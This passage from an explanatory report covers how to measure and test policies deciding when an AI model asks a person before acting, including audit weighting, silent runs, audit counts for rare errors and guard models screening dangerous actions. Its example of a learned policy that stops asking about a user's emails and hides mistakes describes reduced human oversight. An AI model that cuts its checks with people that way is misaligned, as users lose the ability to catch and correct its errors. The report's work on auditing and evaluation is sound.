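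To fill in the missing verdicts, software picks some of the actions that the assistant took alone, each with a known probability, and somebody checks whether they were right. Each mistake then counts as 1 divided by its probability of being audited:

**estimated mistakes = sum of 1/(audit probability) over all mistakes found**

If a decision has a one in ten chance of being audited, a mistake in it counts as ten when an audit finds it and as zero otherwise. Each mistake therefore counts once on average, so the estimate is correct on average however the mistakes are distributed. Decisions that Ana reviewed anyway have a probability of 1, so each mistake in them counts once.

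Suppose the assistant asks Ana about 100 of 500 emails, and she finds 20 mistakes. A colleague checks a random 40 of the other 400 and finds 2 more. Each email the colleague checked represents 10, so the assistant missed about 20 of 40 mistakes, or 50%. Without this weighting, the miss rate would be 2 of 22, or 9%. The 50% estimate is rough, because 2 mistakes in 40 emails are consistent with anywhere from 2 to 68 in the 400.

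The probability of checking a decision can differ between decision types, but it can't be zero for any of them, and the software has to record it at the time. Checking only the decisions that look suspicious may find more mistakes, but it can't show how many remain.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses this correction. A model that reads images and text scores each post for low quality. Posts above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass with occasional audits. Gao and colleagues also tested retraining the model mainly on errors already on record. When the half of posts with the lowest scores passed automatically, the retrained model missed 72% of the low-quality posts, compared with 16% after retraining on a random sample. A learned policy that trains only on the cases it asked about could fail in the same way.

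Automated judges can make audits go further, provided that people still check a random sample. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, start with a model's guess about every case and use the audited ones to correct it:

**estimate for one case = guess + (verdict − guess) / audit probability**

The second part applies only to audited cases. The average over all cases is unbiased even if the guesses are poor, though good guesses make it more precise. A partly simulated comparison of four agents tested the usual method, which measures a judge's error rates once and applies them to every agent. This method was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, each agent's average error stayed below 0.3 points.

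### Silent running and limited release

In a silent run, the old policy makes every decision, and the new one only records what it would have done. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* distinguishes reviewing proposed actions from shadow evaluation, in which the software writes to real target objects while the production version stays authoritative. A list of proposals is enough to compare two escalation policies. But a fault such as sending an order twice after a restart appears only if the software places orders, which it can do in a copy of the ordering system.

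The developer can audit only the decisions on which the policies disagree. A silent run also includes situations too recent for the replay. But it can't show how Ana reacts to extra questions, because she never sees them. The new policy also learns from the answers to the old policy's questions, so it may develop differently once it asks its own.

A limited release can test both policies. The developer could start with Ana's orders, where mistakes are minor, and choose at random which policy runs each week. Switching policies between decisions on the same day would be a poor test, because one policy's questions would leave her tired when the other's arrived. The developer should also decide in advance what would end the trial, such as one email sent to the wrong client, and keep the old policy ready.

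Companies often release a feature to one group of customers at a time, which limits the damage from a fault but doesn't provide a fair comparison. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, while large organisations could still choose whether to use it. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise adopters, people using auto mode produce about 25% more sets of code changes. Those people were not chosen at random, so they may have been more productive anyway.

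### How many audits a rare error takes

By the earlier formula for a record without errors, a colleague would have to audit 149 unreviewed emails and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of Ana's unreviewed emails are wrong. If the audits find one mistake, the number rises to 236. If the assistant sends 20 emails a week without review and the colleague audits a tenth of them, 149 audits take about a year and a half. If the colleague audits half of each week's emails, they take 15 weeks.

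These are minimum numbers, and a good policy can easily fail the test. If 1% of the emails are wrong, which is half the limit, the chance of 149 clean audits is 22%. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need more than 900 audits. The office may decide that this is too much work for one decision type and keep asking Ana about email.

A 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, so a developer who checks the result after every audit and stops when it is good is more likely to be misled by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated ordinary intervals after each case. The intervals contained the true values after every case in only 53.5% of the series. A method designed for repeated looks achieved this in 99.5%, although its final intervals were wider on average.

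That method's guarantee assumes that the agent stays the same during the test. Because a learned policy changes, the developer should freeze one version, test it, and start a new count after each substantial update.

### Comparing the costs

This example uses invented scores. Each manager has 250 decisions of each type, of which 100 have a confidence score of 0.99, 80 have 0.93 and 70 have 0.80. The scores are calibrated, each question counts as one interruption, and asking always prevents any mistake on that decision.

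With a fixed threshold of 0.90, the assistant asks about the 70 decisions that score 0.80 and acts on the other 180. On average, it makes 100 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.07 = 6.6 mistakes in each group of 250 decisions. It would make 20.6 if it acted on every decision, and 1 if it acted only on those that score 0.99. The table multiplies these averages by Ana's and Ben's error costs and adds the questions.

| Person and decision type | Fixed threshold of 0.90 | The four specific thresholds | Ana's email errors wrongly set to 4 |
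|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, orders | 6.6 × 4 + 70 = 96.4 | 20.6 × 4 + 0 = 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Ana, emails | 6.6 × 50 + 70 = 400 | 1 × 50 + 150 = 200 | 20.6 × 50 + 0 = 1,030 |
| Ben, orders | 6.6 × 20 + 70 = 202 | 1 × 20 + 150 = 170 | 170 |
| Ben, emails | 6.6 × 10 + 70 = 136 | 6.6 × 10 + 70 = 136 | 136 |
| **Total cost** | **834.4** | **588.4** | **1,418.4** |
| **Questions** | **280** | **370** | **220** |

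The specific thresholds lower the total by about 29%, even though the assistant asks 90 more questions. The total falls because the assistant stops asking about Ana's orders and asks more about her emails and Ben's orders. Ana's emails account for 200 of the 246 interruptions saved, so a developer could get most of the benefit by changing one threshold.

The last column shows what happens if the policy wrongly learns that a bad email costs Ana 4 instead of 50, perhaps because she approved many emails without reading them. The assistant then sends every email without asking, and the total is about 70% higher than with the fixed threshold.

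A fixed threshold of 0.95 does better than 0.90 on these decisions. The assistant would then act only on decisions scored 0.99. Its mistakes would cost 4 + 50 + 20 + 10 = 84 and its 600 questions would add 600, for a total of 684. The four thresholds save only 14% compared with this, and the saving now comes from asking fewer questions. If the chance of the mistake about Ana's email is more than about 12%, the fixed threshold of 0.95 has a lower expected cost than the four thresholds.

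Luck can also hide a gain of this size, because a single bad email costs 50. If the developer tested each policy on a separate set of 1,000 similar decisions, the fixed threshold of 0.90 would appear to cost less than the four thresholds about one time in twenty, and the fixed threshold of 0.95 would do so about one time in eight.

### What each measure hides

The table below shows how the same policies score on four common measures. A missed error is a mistake the assistant makes when acting alone, and a needless question is one about an action that was right.

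| Policy | Share handled alone | Missed errors | Needless questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.90 | 72% | 26.4 | 224 | 834.4 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.95 | 40% | 4.0 | 522 | 684.0 |
| Four specific thresholds | 63% | 29.2 | 317 | 588.4 |
| Four thresholds, with Ana's email cost wrong | 78% | 48.8 | 186 | 1,418.4 |

With the fixed threshold of 0.90, the assistant handles more decisions alone, misses fewer errors and asks fewer needless questions than with the four specific thresholds. It does worse only on total cost, because a wrong toner order and a careless email to a client are equally bad under the other measures. The most harmful policy handles the most decisions alone and asks the fewest needless questions. Some needless questions are useful because each one adds a verdict to Ana's record.

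Total cost is the best single measure, but it depends on the error costs the developer enters. If the test used the wrong error cost of 4 for Ana's emails, the harmful policy would total 470.8, against 530.8 for the fixed threshold of 0.90, and would look like an improvement. The developer should therefore base the error costs on what Ana says, not on the policy being tested.

Many small savings can also outweigh a rare disaster in the total. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. The office could similarly reject any policy that would have sent a contract to the wrong client, whatever its total.

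The risk–coverage curve shows how a confidence score performs at every threshold. Coverage is the share of decisions the assistant handles alone, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarizes performance in a single number. The curve is useful for comparing two confidence scores on the same decisions, but it too treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, the four thresholds have a risk of 4.6% at 63% coverage, which looks worse than the fixed threshold's 3.7% at 72%.

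The area also depends on how hard the test cases are. Turan reports an area of about 0.37 for a guard using Claude Haiku on 125 proposed actions. Because 83 of those actions were dangerous, even a guard that ranked every safe action ahead of every dangerous one would have an area of about 0.30. A guard using Claude Sonnet had an area of 0.35, but it could safely let through only a few actions. The area doesn't show this limit because it averages over many thresholds that nobody would choose.

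For each human intervention in CowCorpus, Guo and colleagues calculate their timing score as follows:

**timing score = σ(c − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1)**

Here c is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise, d is how many steps early each false alarm came, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because d is squared, the penalty for a question ten steps early is 25 times that for a question two steps early, though each interrupts the person once. The score also doesn't account for how bad a missed mistake would have been. The printed formula gives 0.68 to a model that never predicts an intervention, but Guo and colleagues report 0 for that model, so their calculation presumably handles missed interventions differently.

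### Which comparisons use a strong baseline

In a fair comparison, the fixed threshold uses the same confidence score as the learned policy and is tuned on the same data. Otherwise, the learned policy may win only because its confidence score is better or because the threshold was poorly chosen.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with thresholds on five uncertainty scores for detecting glaucoma in a set of 101,442 images. They tried up to 200 thresholds for each score. The thresholds generally did better. One learned method stopped improving accuracy once it passed about 15% of the images to a person, and the other at about 40%. One of them had learned to pass on mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it was likely to be wrong about them. The learned methods also had more trouble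 than the thresholds when the researchers blurred the images or added noise.

Some thresholds worked poorly. With one of the five scores, accuracy fell as the system sent more images to the doctor, and with others, a tiny change in the threshold could make it send every image. The study measured accuracy only on the images that the system kept, so its results couldn't show the benefit of a learned method identifying which cases the doctor handles well.

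The main advantage a learned rule can have is knowing where the person or model it defers to will be right. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies small models that pass work to larger ones, a learned rule may offer no benefit if nobody can predict where the second model will be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) compares methods fairly by ranking the cases by each method's score and passing on the same number for each, so no method can win just by asking more often. The baselines include a plain confidence threshold and random choice.

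Some of the most relevant studies of agents have weaker baselines. Guo and colleagues did not compare their trained models with a tuned threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju scored their fine-tuned model by how often it matched the cost formula. Applying the formula directly would have scored 100%, so their result can't show that learning improves on it.

### Trials with real users

The strongest evidence from daily use in 2026 comes from Pinterest. Gao and colleagues ran the new system silently beside the old one for three weeks before switching. After the switch, it passed 42% of the difficult posts without review, up from 20%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. Reviewers became 25.7% more productive, and operating costs fell by 16.2%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. More importantly, the improvement came from a better score. The new system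 still uses one threshold for everyone, so the trial did not test whether thresholds should differ between people.

Studies of individual users have been short. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* were told the session would take about 15 minutes. That is too little time for an agent to learn someone's habits, or for the person to grow careless as they might over months.

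The live trial by Guo and colleagues was also short, at 20 tasks per person. They combined the ratings of the 4 returning participants and the 12 new ones because a statistical test found no significant difference between the groups. However, for two of the six questions they report only that the p-value was above 0.01. Most researchers would call a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 significant, and with only four people in one group, the test could easily have missed other differences.

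No published field trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a personal learned policy or a well-tuned fixed threshold and followed them for months. Such a trial would have to measure mistakes through random audits as well as ask people how they liked the agent, because users may not notice the mistakes themselves. Ana, for example, might give high ratings to an assistant that stopped asking about her emails, and learn of its mistakes only when a client complained.
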